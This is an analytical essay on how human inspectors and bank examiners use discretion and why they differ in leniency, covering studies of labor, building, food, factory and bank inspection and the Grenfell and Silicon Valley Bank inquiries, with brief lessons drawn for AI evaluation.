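Much of the supervision that inspectors respond to comes from other inspectors. The economist Michael Piore interviewed labor inspectors and their managers in southern Europe and Latin America, where many countries follow a French model. In *Sociology, Street-Level Bureaucracy, and the Management of the Public Sector* (2010), he explains that under this model, a single agency enforces the whole labor code, far more than an inspector can check at any workplace. Inspectors choose what to pursue, and may agree on a plan to bring an employer into compliance gradually. American inspectors work for narrower agencies that mostly find violations and impose fines.

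Some of the choices are purely personal. A French inspector was surprised to learn that he was known in his district as a "firebug" because he always looked for fire escapes. He traced the habit to a fire on the upper floors of a building in Brazil, which was widely reported in the newspapers when he first moved there. He may not have been stricter than his colleagues overall, but he was probably more likely than they were to notice a blocked exit.

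Piore argues that most decisions nevertheless follow unwritten rules. Inspectors tell each other stories about difficult cases over lunch or a beer, and new recruits learn from these stories what a sensible inspector would do. The rules change as new kinds of cases come up. Inspectors follow them because they want their colleagues' respect, especially when outsiders are hostile and colleagues are their only source of support. Piore doesn't say how many interviews he did or compare how different inspectors decided the same case, so he explains how the rules spread but not how much they reduce disagreement.

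The political theorist Bernardo Zacka saw something similar while working as a receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency. In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), he describes staff drifting toward one of three narrow attitudes: indifference, caring for clients at any cost, or hunting for cheats. Colleagues with different attitudes kept each other from going too far by challenging one another, a check that is lost when everyone on a team shares one attitude.

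Managers can influence the unwritten rules only if inspectors will listen to them. In France, a farmer shot dead a trainee inspector and her colleague during a visit. The ministry was slow to condemn the killings, and the minister later refused inspectors time off to mark the anniversary. Morocco hired 30 graduates into a corps of 300 inspectors, which gave managers a chance to change its culture. Then one of the recruits was accused of making a false arrest, his superiors failed to support him, and he went to jail. Piore says these episodes set inspectors against their superiors in both countries. In the Dominican Republic, the labor minister had given inspectors more authority, and he and the head of the inspectorate met them in local offices several times a year to argue over priorities.

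In a French pilot study, Piore and his colleagues asked inspectors to keep annotated diaries and then discuss them as a group. Piore suggests that an office director could run such meetings and focus on similar cases that inspectors had treated differently. He also describes an experiment where hospital doctors wrote a standard treatment for each condition. Doctors could depart from a standard but had to explain why, and they periodically revised the standards to cover the exceptions.

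Belgium's agency also collects inspectors' reasons for diverging from the checklist, but it counts each inspector's divergences as a measure of performance. Piore warns against this combination. An inspector who expects trouble for diverging from the checklist will do it less often, and the agency then learns less about where the checklist is wrong.

### Whose side inspectors take

The sociologist Robin Bartram spent eight months as an intern in Chicago's buildings department, interviewed 20 inspectors and watched more than 60 inspections. She first reported this research in *Picking Battles with Buildings* (2018), and her book *Stacked Decks* (2022) grew out of it. The inspectors she followed answered complaints about homes, and they told her repeatedly that every building has violations. The city gets about 40,000 calls a year about building problems and has 168 inspectors, according to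 the news outlet Injustice Watch. An inspector who finds a violation can ignore it, send a notice that nobody follows up, or refer the owner for a fine or to housing court.

Bartram saw inspectors treat owners with money and lawyers more harshly than owners without them, the reverse of what the theory in the previous section suggests. An inspector she calls Nick revisited a three-unit building that was already in court over a dangerous porch and garage. The owner had inherited the building and could not afford the upkeep. Nick found newly smashed windows and crumbling masonry but did not list them, and he asked the judge to give her more time. Another inspector, Malcolm, went to an apartment building whose landlord had let a bedbug infestation run for months. He wrote up some loose wires that he said he would normally have ignored.

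Bartram attributes the pattern to the inspectors' shared view of who deserves leniency. Most of them had worked in construction and came from neighborhoods of modest family homes. They saw struggling homeowners as people like themselves and big landlords as people who could pay. Office culture reinforced this view, as Piore would expect. Inspectors enjoyed telling each other about the large buildings they had sent to court, and veterans mocked newcomers who cited every violation.

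The prediction about weaker parties therefore probably holds only where powerful parties can offer inspectors something or make their lives difficult. Chicago's inspectors had secure city jobs with pensions, and judges rarely questioned their testimony, so landlords had little to offer or threaten them with. Sympathy can influence inspectors more when they depend less on the party they inspect. A permanent official at the EU AI Office might likewise be tougher on a giant developer than on a start-up. An auditor whom the developer pays depends on that developer, and one who trained alongside the developer's staff may see them as Nick saw the homeowner.

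Coping may also explain part of the leniency. Nick said he did not want to add to the owner's headache "or ours". An owner with no money will probably not make the repairs, so citing her creates work for inspectors without fixing anything.

Workload can also put weaker businesses at a disadvantage, even when inspectors sympathize with them. One of the Belgian inspectors thought that a large company had no excuse for breaking the rules, but that a shopkeeper working alone deserved some understanding. Yet the agency's targets gave inspectors a reason to visit small businesses, because those visits took less time. A small business could therefore be inspected more often, even if the inspector treated it more gently.

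The people inspectors favored did not necessarily benefit. Bartram found that homes lost value when owners left violations unfixed, and that rents rose when landlords had to make repairs. Her later analysis, *The Cost of Code Violations*, found the rent increases again. The inspectors thought mainly about the landlord they were punishing, but tenants paid for part of the repairs through higher rents.

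### From ride-alongs to the whole city

Bartram rode along with inspectors, so she saw violations they noticed but did not record, and heard their reasons minutes later. No database contains this information. But she did most of her ride-alongs with three men, a supervisor arranged half of her interviews, and inspectors may behave differently with a sociologist in the car. Over ten years the city recorded 982,737 violations of the kind she studied. Sixty inspections cannot show how often inspectors were lenient, just as interviews with AI auditors in New York cannot show how often audits there go wrong.

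She therefore compared violations across 2,181 small census areas, relative to the number of complaints in each. Inspectors recorded 5.4 percent fewer violations where the share of homes in small owner-occupied buildings was ten percentage points higher, and 5.6 percent more where the share in large rental buildings was ten points higher.

Both results fit what she saw, but neither proves that inspectors treated the same facts differently. A large apartment building has more stairs, windows and porches that can be defective, so an inspector answering one complaint can find more violations there. She controlled for the age of buildings, overcrowding and missing kitchens, but had no direct measure of the buildings' state of repair.

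The same statistics also showed a pattern that Bartram had not seen while riding with inspectors. Inspectors recorded more violations in areas with more Black, Asian or Hispanic residents. In the model that tested leniency toward homeowners, violations were between 2.6 and 4.3 percent higher for every ten percentage points more of these residents, depending on the group. Bartram suggests three possible reasons. Some inspectors may be prejudiced. Discrimination may have left minority residents in worse housing than her data captured, with faults too dangerous to overlook. Or inspectors may judge how hard an owner is trying without allowing for the obstacles that discrimination has created. To tell these apart, researchers would need several inspectors to assess the same buildings independently, or a record of everything each inspector saw but chose not to write down.

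## What inspection and bank examination records show

A high violation count can mean a strict inspector or a site with more wrong with it, which was Bartram's difficulty with Chicago's large apartment buildings. Researchers with thousands of records can get around this by comparing visits to the same site under different conditions, or by finding places where inspectors are assigned to sites by a schedule. If an inspector's sites are no worse than everyone else's, a lasting difference in findings probably comes from the inspector.

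### Food inspectors late in the day

For *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel studied about 12,000 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. They compared inspections of the same establishment at different points in an inspector's working day. An inspector's earlier visits that day don't affect how clean the next restaurant is, so a drop in citations after several hours of inspections suggests a change in the inspector's behavior.

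Inspectors cited nearly 4 percent fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, or about 14 percent fewer after four hours, apparently because they were tired. They also cited about 5 percent fewer when a visit might keep them past their usual finishing time, which suggests they were hurrying.

Each extra violation an inspector found at one establishment also raised the count at the next by roughly 1.5 percent. The effect was stronger when the earlier establishment had deteriorated than when it had improved. Inspectors presumably look harder after seeing a filthy kitchen.

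These results support the prediction that enforcers under time pressure make fewer findings. Because they compare visits to the same place, they also address the concern that inspectors save their easiest visits for the end of the day. The records cannot show whether inspectors found too little in the afternoon or too much in the morning, but it is easier to miss a violation than to invent one, so the afternoon reports are probably less accurate. An AI evaluator who gets access to a model a few days before its release may work under similar time pressure for the whole evaluation.

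### Who audits a factory, and who pays

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labor, excessive hours and unsafe conditions. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when their team was all male, had less training or experience, or included someone who had audited the factory before. They also reported fewer when the supplier, rather than the brand, paid for the audit.

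Audit teams were not assigned to factories at random, so the study had to adjust statistically for differences between factories. This method is weaker than comparing visits to the same kitchen. For example, a supplier that pays for its own audit may have fixed problems beforehand, so the auditor would find less without being lenient. Only a trial that changed who pays at otherwise similar factories could settle whether payment affects leniency.

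The finding on repeat visits also has more than one possible explanation. The factory may have fixed what the auditor flagged last time, or auditors may stop looking for what they missed on the first visit or grow friendly with the managers. The gender result is even harder to explain from records. Many factory workers are women, and some may be more willing to tell a female auditor about harassment, but a count of violations isn't enough to confirm that.

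Even with these doubts, the payment result supports the prediction that auditors soften their findings when they depend on the company they audit. This is a concern for AI because a developer that pays for its own audits and rehires the same auditor for each new model would create two of the conditions under which factory auditors reported less.

### Polluting plants far from the office

Inspectors can also cope with a heavy workload by putting off some visits. Kaplaner and Steinebach (2023), in *Coping practices and the spatial dimension of authority design*, looked for this in more than 2,000 inspection reports on industrial plants in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The state ranks each plant by the danger it poses to its surroundings, and inspectors must return to a high-risk plant after one year, a medium-risk plant after two and a low-risk plant after three. They compared these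 deadlines with 1,497 gaps between visits, so their measure does not depend on how strictly anyone judged a plant.

A typical inspection was roughly on time, though the average one was ten days late. Inspectors reached a plant an hour's drive from their office 17 to 21 days later, relative to its deadline, than a plant next to the office. Each additional plant awaiting a visit in the district added about a day to the delay.

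Inspectors also visited high-risk plants 51 to 77 days later than low-risk ones, again relative to the deadline. Most of this difference arose because inspectors went to low-risk plants early. The three-year deadline for those plants leaves plenty of room to choose a convenient day. Inspectors still visited high-risk plants far more often. By one estimate, the interval between visits was 669 days shorter than at low-risk plants, compared with the 730 days that the law implies. The effect of distance, by contrast, came mainly from late visits to remote plants.

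The prediction that attention drifts to what is easy to reach therefore holds here, though the delays are modest and there is little sign that inspectors avoided dangerous plants. The researchers had expected shortcuts to be rare in Baden-Württemberg because it is rich, has a Green-led government and has a strong tradition of following rules. They also left out plants with any gap under 180 days between inspections, to avoid counting follow-up visits after a violation, so the results describe routine inspections and don't show how quickly inspectors return to a plant they know is in trouble.

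When a plant's operator hired a state-certified expert to handle the preparations, the inspection took place almost two months sooner. That is an advantage of private help, but the study measured only speed. The factory audits are a reason to check whether such help also makes findings more lenient.

In AI evaluation, the equivalent of distance is difficulty of access. An evaluator can start testing a publicly available model the same day, but may need weeks to negotiate access to an unreleased one. Regulators could check for the German pattern by recording when each evaluation was due and when it began.

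### Two regulators for the same bank

Bank examination comes closer to a controlled experiment. Examiners visit most American banks every 12 or 18 months, read documents, review loans and meet the managers. They then rate the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and choose an overall rating, called CAMELS after the six initials, from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest). An overall rating of 3 or worse brings much stricter supervision. The rating also affects the bank's deposit insurance premiums and whether it may merge or open branches.

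Under the Riegle Act of 1994, state and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013, final version 2014) to compare the two groups' ratings. The calendar decides whose turn it is, so a bank cannot choose its examiner, and its health should not be systematically worse in federal years. Any lasting difference between its federal and state ratings should therefore come from the examiners. Banks of this type made up about 80 percent of US commercial banks by number and 38 percent by assets.

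Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners upgraded more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. The difference appeared in all six parts of the rating and was largest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

The true difference may be larger, because banks began to improve some of their figures before a federal examination, so federal examiners tended to see better figures than usual. Once the examination began, banks reported more bad loans and higher capital. The authors take this as a sign that federal examiners made banks admit problems and correct them.

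Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues rejected the explanation that state and federal examiners were dividing the labor, with state examiners doing a routine check and federal examiners following up. Under that arrangement, state examiners would not keep reversing federal examiners' conclusions. State leniency also grew when the local economy was weak, which is when a thorough examination matters most.

States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay government aid after the 2008 crisis. This does not prove that leniency caused the failures, because a weak local economy can both make examiners more lenient and cause banks to fail. Banks with a wider gap between their federal and state ratings were also more likely to fail later. This strengthens the case that leniency contributed, since it concerns individual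 banks, but federal examiners could have been tougher on banks that were already in danger.

State regulators complained that two of the study's four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system and had not consulted them, according to an article on Sumit Agarwal's website. Their point about the authors' position is fair, but it does not explain why the pattern follows the calendar. However, few outsiders can repeat the analysis because CAMELS ratings are confidential.

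### Examiners and their next jobs

"Inconsistent Regulators" also tested why state examiners were milder than federal ones. The strongest explanation was concern for the local economy, and local unemployment had the largest effect of any factor measured. A downgrade can reduce a bank's lending, and state officials answer to the people this would hurt. Some state agencies also lacked the money and skilled staff to enforce the rules properly. The paper found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the revolving door, in which regulators go easy on an industry because they hope to work in it.

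This is closer to Lipsky's account of conflicting goals than to bribery, though the effect on a local bank is much the same as if the bank had captured the agency.

Three of the same authors, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, studied career moves directly in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They used a large number of regulators' published résumés to trace when people moved between regulatory agencies and private employers, then compared these moves with the number of enforcement actions in each state.

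Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This fits Che's argument about expertise, because that is when banks most need people who understand the rules. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, more regulators should leave when enforcement is slack. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi also found that regulators left more often in good economic times, and that agencies had growing trouble keeping staff, especially the better educated.

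Both papers count against the simplest version of the revolving-door prediction, but neither tracked individual examiners' decisions about the banks that later hired them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann had such data for patents, and in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) they found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. A statewide average could hide the same behavior among a few bank examiners.

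The bank results may also apply poorly to AI because the jobs differ. Bank examiners stay for about 14 years on average and have secure jobs with fixed pay scales. A skilled AI evaluator can expect a job offer from a developer much sooner and has only a few developers to please.

### Half the weight on management

Agarwal and Seru later studied individual examiners rather than agencies, working with Morais and a fourth economist on *Noisy Experts?* (2024). They examined 13,020 ratings by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. They first predicted each rating from the bank's accounts, its state and the date, then treated the difference between the actual and predicted ratings as the examiner's discretion.

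Part of the difference between actual and predicted ratings is useful knowledge. An examiner may have learned in a meeting that the chief executive ignores warnings, which a balance sheet wouldn't show. But examiners rotate among the banks in their area, so no examiner should consistently get banks with worse hidden problems. Someone whose ratings are always harsher than predicted is therefore probably a harsh examiner. The study found that tough examiners did not get banks with weaker accounts, or with loans that soon went bad.

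Examiners' leniency had a standard deviation of about 0.135 points, compared with 0.66 for ratings as a whole. Stable differences in leniency therefore account for only about 4 percent of the variance in ratings (0.135² divided by 0.66²). But small differences matter near the line between 2 and 3. In the paper's simulations, 4.2 percent of banks that would otherwise have received a 2 got a 3 or worse because of the examiner, and 5 percent got a 1.

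Federal examiners were again tougher than state examiners, by 0.07 points on average. But individual examiners differed just as widely within each group, so putting them all in one agency would remove little of the disagreement.

Lenient individuals are also hard to identify. An examiner who had been a full point harsher than predicted at other banks was only 0.19 points harsher at the next one. Lead examiners averaged six examinations in the data, which is too few to measure anyone's habits precisely. A register of AI auditors that removed people for leniency after a few audits would often remove the wrong people.

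The authors then asked how examiners get from six ratings to one. No formula tells them how, so the authors estimated the average weights from the ratings themselves:

| Part of the rating | What examiners judge | Estimated weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | The bank's cushion against losses | 12% |
| Assets | The quality of its loans and investments | 15% |
| Management | How well its directors and managers run it and control risk | 49% |
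| Earnings | Its profits and where they come from | 11% |
| Liquidity and sensitivity to market risk | Whether it can pay withdrawals, and its exposure to interest rates and prices | 13% together |

Bank examiners give management almost as much weight as everything else combined, though a bank's accounts predict its management rating poorly. The weight varies, and averaged 56 percent in the years after the financial crisis. The toughest quarter of examinations put 37 percent more weight on management than the most lenient quarter.

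Suppose two examiners both give a bank a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else. If one gives management a weight of 49 percent, the weighted average is 2.49, which rounds to 2. If the other uses 56 percent, the average is 2.56, which rounds to 3. The second examiner's overall rating puts the bank under much stricter supervision, even though both gave it the same individual ratings.

The paper suggests that examiners trust their impressions from meetings too much, as people often do. That may be part of the explanation, but examiners were also following instructions. Under the existing rating system, they are supposed to give management "special consideration", according to a proposal in the Federal Register (2026). The system also lists the bank's overall performance as a factor in rating management, so bad loans can lower both the management and asset ratings. The estimate of 49 percent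 therefore partly reflects how the rules were written.

Frontier AI evaluators could have the same problem. Two evaluators might agree on a model's hacking ability, the strength of its safeguards and the competence of the company's security team, and still disagree about whether the overall risk is "acceptable". Asking them to record a separate score for each factor would at least show whether they disagree about the facts or about how much each factor should count.

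### What a tougher examiner does to a bank

Banks with bad ratings lend less, but that may be because they are weak. To isolate the effect of the rating, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues looked at how harsh each examiner had been at other banks. A bank that happens to get a harsh examiner receives a slightly worse rating for reasons unrelated to its health, so the researchers can use its later behavior to estimate the effect of that harshness.

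They estimate that a rating one full point worse raises a bank's main capital ratio by 1.8 percentage points and cuts its annual loan growth by 9.7 percentage points within a year. The effects lasted for two or three years, though the later estimates are less precise. The estimates also include the effects of anything else a tough examiner does, such as pressing managers for changes. Examiners rarely differ by a whole point. If the effect is proportional, an examiner who is tougher by the typical 0.135 points would cut loan growth by about 1.3 percentage points.

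Unpredictable examiners may also influence banks before an examination. In states where ratings differed more from what the banks' accounts predicted, banks held somewhat more capital and lent less, even after controlling for past ratings. The paper calls this evidence suggestive. Bankers cannot see each other's ratings, so they would have to infer the unpredictability from how other banks behave.

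Some of this inconsistency may not be harmful. Repullo (2025) points out in *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise* that noise encourages banks to be prudent. An AI developer that could not predict its evaluator might likewise leave a wider safety margin. But a bank that draws a lenient examiner is encouraged to be less prudent, and uncertainty is an inefficient way to encourage caution if the regulator could simply ask for more capital.

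### Whether judgment improves the ratings

Examiners' discretion would be worth some inconsistency if it helped them spot trouble. This is hard to test because a bad rating can prompt a bank to reform, which makes the rating look wrong. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues therefore looked at loans that banks had already made and followed them only into the next quarter, when a new rating could hardly affect whether borrowers paid.

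Discretion made bank examiners' ratings more informative. When examiners rated a bank worse than its accounts predicted, more of its loans went bad in the following quarter. Their ratings also forecast better than a simple model that used only the accounts. But the examiners who departed most from the predicted ratings forecast no better than their colleagues, so their extra discretion seems to have added only noise.

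The authors then recalculated the overall ratings with fixed weights, cutting management's share to 29 percent. The new ratings were slightly better at predicting which banks' loans would deteriorate. The examiners' ratings were better at predicting a bank's rating a year later, though the next examiner may have stayed close to the last rating.

The paper's advice to put moderate limits on discretion is based on this evidence, which is fairly thin. The improvement was small, and one quarter is a short time to judge management. A board that ignores its risk officers may do no visible damage for years, so a test on existing loans probably undervalues the management rating. Repullo also thinks the claim about high-discretion examiners should be toned down, because the statistical difference is marginal. He doubts that anyone can fully separate noise from the knowledge examiners gain on site,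 since that knowledge is uncertain.

A revised version of the paper, *Weighted Noise*, adds a comparison with machine-learning models. The models did better than the examiners at narrow forecasting tasks but could not reproduce their overall assessments. The simple model's result is therefore not a reason to avoid software. An agency could give examiners a good forecast of loan losses and still need them to judge whether a bank's managers are telling the truth.

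### Which predictions hold up

The prediction that enforcers reach different findings on the same facts has the best support. The evidence comes from rotation and from cases in which state and federal examiners examined a bank at the same time and wrote separate reports. According to Repullo's summary of the revised paper, they disagreed in 28 percent of these cases, and about management in 31 percent. Such joint examinations are unusual, so these figures may not apply to ordinary ones. No one has had the same examiner rate the same bank twice without remembering the first rating, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences between examiners.

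The evidence seems to support only part of the prediction about dependence. The factory audits suggest that money makes findings more lenient, but the bank studies give little sign that the prospect of future jobs does. The prediction did not cover another form of dependence, state examiners' concern for local employment, but officials whose governments want AI companies to grow may have a similar concern.

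These records offer little test of whether weaker parties get harsher treatment. The largest American banks do not rotate among examiners in the regular way, so Agarwal, Morais and colleagues had to exclude them. They are the banks most like a frontier AI developer, with large legal departments and much influence. None of the studies compares a site's paperwork with its actual practices, so they do not test the prediction that added rules mostly produce paperwork.

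Records also omit violations that inspectors notice but let pass, as the inspectors Bartram studied did. The methods also need many cases. It took thousands of examinations to detect differences of about a tenth of a point, and there will never be that many evaluations of frontier developers. An agency could learn more from a few cases by having two teams evaluate the same model separately.

### Regulators narrow the examiner's judgment

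US bank regulators have been limiting examiners' discretion since 2025. In March of that year the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop considering reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity will hurt a bank. The Federal Reserve followed in June. American Banker's *Examiner discretion takes center stage in CAMELS debate* reports that Republicans and banking-industry witnesses at a House hearing wanted to go further and curtail or abolish the rating examiners give a bank's management.

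In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates the regulators, proposed the first broad revision of CAMELS in 30 years. Its members had analyzed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and also found that management had the most influence on the overall rating. The proposal would delete the instruction to give management "special consideration". Examiners could go beyond the listed factors only in exceptional circumstances or where banking practices had changed, and would have to write down why, as the doctors did in the hospital experiment Piore described.

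These changes are broadly in line with the research, but the proposal would also make bad ratings harder to give. Weak risk management would generally justify a 3 or worse for management only if it resulted in "material financial risk". Examiners would also no longer treat how well managers respond to recommendations from auditors and supervisors as a separate factor. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues tested giving management less weight, which could reduce noise. They did not test raising the threshold for criticizing it, which would make ratings more lenient even if every examiner agreed.

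Banks had asked for a change like this. Greg Baer, head of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, said that management had had "undue weight", according to American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul*. The regulators argue that examiners have spent too much effort on policies and documentation, which can distract from real financial dangers. This is a serious argument and is consistent with the prediction about paperwork. But Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, warns that less scrutiny of management would keep regulators from seeing future problems. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had received an overall 3 because of its management rating, although it received a 2 on every other component. The FFIEC acknowledged that banks might neglect risk controls that no longer affect their ratings, but it expected the costs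 to be modest.

The new threshold also restores some of the discretion that the proposal removes. In August, Campbell (2026) reported in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected that "material financial risk" had no clear legal meaning. One examiner may see such a risk in a bank that has no plan for a sudden rise in interest rates, while another may wait until losses appear. A week after that report, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued final standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

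On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC (2026) announced its final revisions to CAMELS, which keep the system's basic structure and focus ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's condition. The announcement did not list the individual changes. The council can only recommend the new system, and each agency must adopt it separately. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). Its examiners will keep using the old system until the OCC adopts the changes.

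## What inquiries into failed inspection found

Inspection records leave out most of what the inspector was thinking. After a disaster, investigators can read emails and meeting notes and question the people involved, so they can often find out what an inspector knew and why he did not act. Official investigations of a London tower block, a Californian bank and a peanut plant in Georgia tried to do this, with varying success.

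### The surveyor at Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower, a block of public housing in west London, caught fire on 14 June 2017, and 72 people died. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the building in aluminum panels with a polyethylene core, which were the main reason the fire spread so fast. English law required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", and government guidance said insulation on buildings over 18 meters tall should be "of limited combustibility", which the insulation at Grenfell was not. The council's building control department had to check the work against these rules, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) concluded that the department "wholly failed" to protect the public.

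John Hoban, the surveyor in charge from late 2013, had worked for the council for more than 25 years. He knew which panels the builders were using, because the contractor had told him and he had seen them on site. He also knew that cladding could spread fire and that manufacturers often presented fire tests misleadingly. But he had never overseen the recladding of a residential tower, did not know how the panels' core would react to fire, and had not read the main guidance on how insulated walls perform in a fire. He accepted a claim that the insulation had passed a large-scale fire test without checking whether the wall in the test resembled the one at Grenfell.

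Some of the information he lacked was available in his own office. At the end of 2013 the department's fire engineer, Paul Hanson, sent the manager a guide that warned of misleading claims about fire performance. In October 2015 the deputy manager attended a meeting where London surveyors heard that one manufacturer had confirmed its PIR insulation was combustible. PIR is a plastic foam like the one on most of the tower. The manager did not know whether his deputy had passed on the information.

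Hoban, the council inspector who approved Grenfell Tower, recalled overseeing between 120 and 130 projects at once. The department had cut his team from 12 people to four or five and given each surveyor all the work in one area, however complex, according to Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell reviewing 130 projects*. He came in at weekends and tried to visit the tower every month, but he did not go between 15 May and 17 August 2015, while the cladding was going up, because he was busy and trusted the professionals on the job. His manager denied that the workload had grown much, but the manager's own notes, which he disclosed only after testifying, show he knew that Hoban was struggling to make site visits.

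A month before the Grenfell Tower fire, a maintenance engineer tested the building's new smoke ventilation system, though he had only worked with simpler ones. According to the log, he had about four minutes per floor, which the inquiry thought was too short for the tests he described. He skipped the ground-floor lobby because he had to leave for an urgent repair.

Overwork explains the missed site visits better than it explains why Hoban approved the plans. The architects applied in August 2014 and sent no drawings for seven weeks. The drawings did not show what type of panel or insulation the builders would use. Hoban could have rejected the application, which would probably have taken less time than assessing it. He told the inquiry he was trying to "work with" the applicant. In November, Hanson advised him that the department could not approve the proposals because information about the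 smoke ventilation was missing. Eight days later, Hoban told the architects to expect a decision notice shortly.

His manager saw little point in rejecting incomplete applications, since builders could carry on regardless. The inquiry called this evidence "rather disturbing", because it meant the law had to give way to the industry's habits. It found that many people in construction, including building control staff, thought the department's job was to provide a service to applicants. Lipsky expected frontline workers to narrow their idea of the job in this way when its goals conflict.

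The law had encouraged that idea. Developers could hire either the council or a private "approved inspector" to check their work, and both charged fees. In its recommendations, the inquiry said that private inspectors' interest in winning and keeping customers conflicted with their duty to the public, and that competition had created a similar conflict for councils. It did not accuse Hoban of favoring anyone for money.

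### Taking away the developer's choice

The Building Safety Act 2022 ended this competition for "higher-risk" buildings, mainly residential blocks at least 18 meters or seven stories tall. Since October 2023, their developers have had to get design approval from the national Building Safety Regulator before starting work, a stage called gateway 2. Developers of most other buildings can still choose who checks them. The inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do these checks.

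The new system has been slow. The law gives the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight for work on an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to wait longer. In August 2025 the median time for new buildings was 43 weeks and the regulator approved 39 percent of applications, according to Housing Today (2026). A new unit then took over these cases from the regulator's struggling multidisciplinary teams and nearly halved the wait within a year. The figures below, published by FIS (2026), a trade body for interior contractors, cover 11 May to 1 August 2026.

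| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Median time | Invalid or withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New buildings | 45 | 91% | 22 weeks | 15 |
| Replacing unsafe cladding and similar repairs | 110 | 85% | 34 weeks | 19 |
| Hospitals | 19 | 84% | 24 weeks | 9 |
| Other work on existing buildings | 166 | 77% | 32 weeks | 257 |

In late February 2026, applications covering 31,191 new homes were waiting for a decision, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data December 2025 to February 2026* (2026). Delays may also leave residents living with dangerous cladding while the regulator considers plans to replace it. *Building control approval application data* shows that decisions on such repairs took 44 weeks in November 2025, when the regulator approved 32 percent of them. In May 2026 NFRC (2026), a roofing trade body, reported that the median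 decision time had risen from 36 weeks to 46, before it fell again over the summer.

Part of this delay comes from the regulator checking applications for missing details, which Hoban failed to do. NFRC notes that a large share of invalid applications lack details of the design or the fire strategy, much as the Grenfell application did. But the regulator's monopoly also removes a source of pressure to be quick. Under the old system, a developer who had to wait for one inspector could hire another next time. Developers now have no alternative, like the clients of the public agencies Lipsky studied.

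It is hard to tell how much of the recent improvement is real. The approval rate for new buildings rose from 39 to 91 percent in about a year. Developers may have learned what a complete application looks like, or the regulator may have become more lenient to clear the backlog. Having a second team reassess a sample of approved designs would help settle this. A regulator that had to approve AI models before release would face the same pressure sooner, since a model can become outdated in 22 weeks.

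### Bank examiners who kept gathering evidence

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, took under seven weeks to review its own conduct. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), staff who had not directly supervised the bank wrote the review, with full access to internal messages and the supervisory record.

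Examiners had been telling SVB about weaknesses in its governance and risk management since 2018. They still rated its management satisfactory for 2018, 2019 and 2020, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. In late 2021 the team responsible for larger banks recognized that SVB's controls were too weak for its size. It did more examinations in early 2022 and lowered the rating for governance and controls that August. By then SVB had grown from $50 billion in assets to about $200 billion.

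Silicon Valley Bank's rating for interest-rate risk changed even more slowly. By January 2023 examiners planned to downgrade it and had "no concerns" about that decision, according to meeting notes described in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. The weaknesses that prompted the downgrade dated back to 2020, according to JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports*, but the downgrade and an enforcement agreement were still unfinished when the bank collapsed. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also criticized supervisors for finding weaknesses without lowering the bank's ratings to match.

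The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* says that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank was, but it also blames an approach that stressed consensus and kept gathering evidence while the bank deteriorated. According to passages quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher burden of proof, although no formal policy required this. Supervisors needed documents and agreement to downgrade a rating, but not to leave it unchanged. An AI evaluator who sees an ambiguous sign of danger could likewise keep asking for more tests until the developer has released the model.

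Critics of the Fed argue instead that examiners focused on the wrong things. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that they issued directives without ranking them or aiming them at the risks that destroyed SVB. It also described the ratings as so subjective that they often had no connection with the bank's actual risk.

The Federal Reserve's list of problems that SVB had not yet fixed gives some support to both explanations. In August 2021 examiners raised the governance of lending procedures and how finely the bank graded its loans, neither of which had much to do with the collapse. But in November 2021 they demanded immediate attention to liquidity risk, the danger of being unable to pay depositors, which was central to the collapse. If examiners were distracted, regulators should narrow what examiners look at, as the new CAMELS rules do, but if examiners were right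 and too slow, regulators should make it easier for them to act on incomplete evidence.

### Deference at the New York Fed

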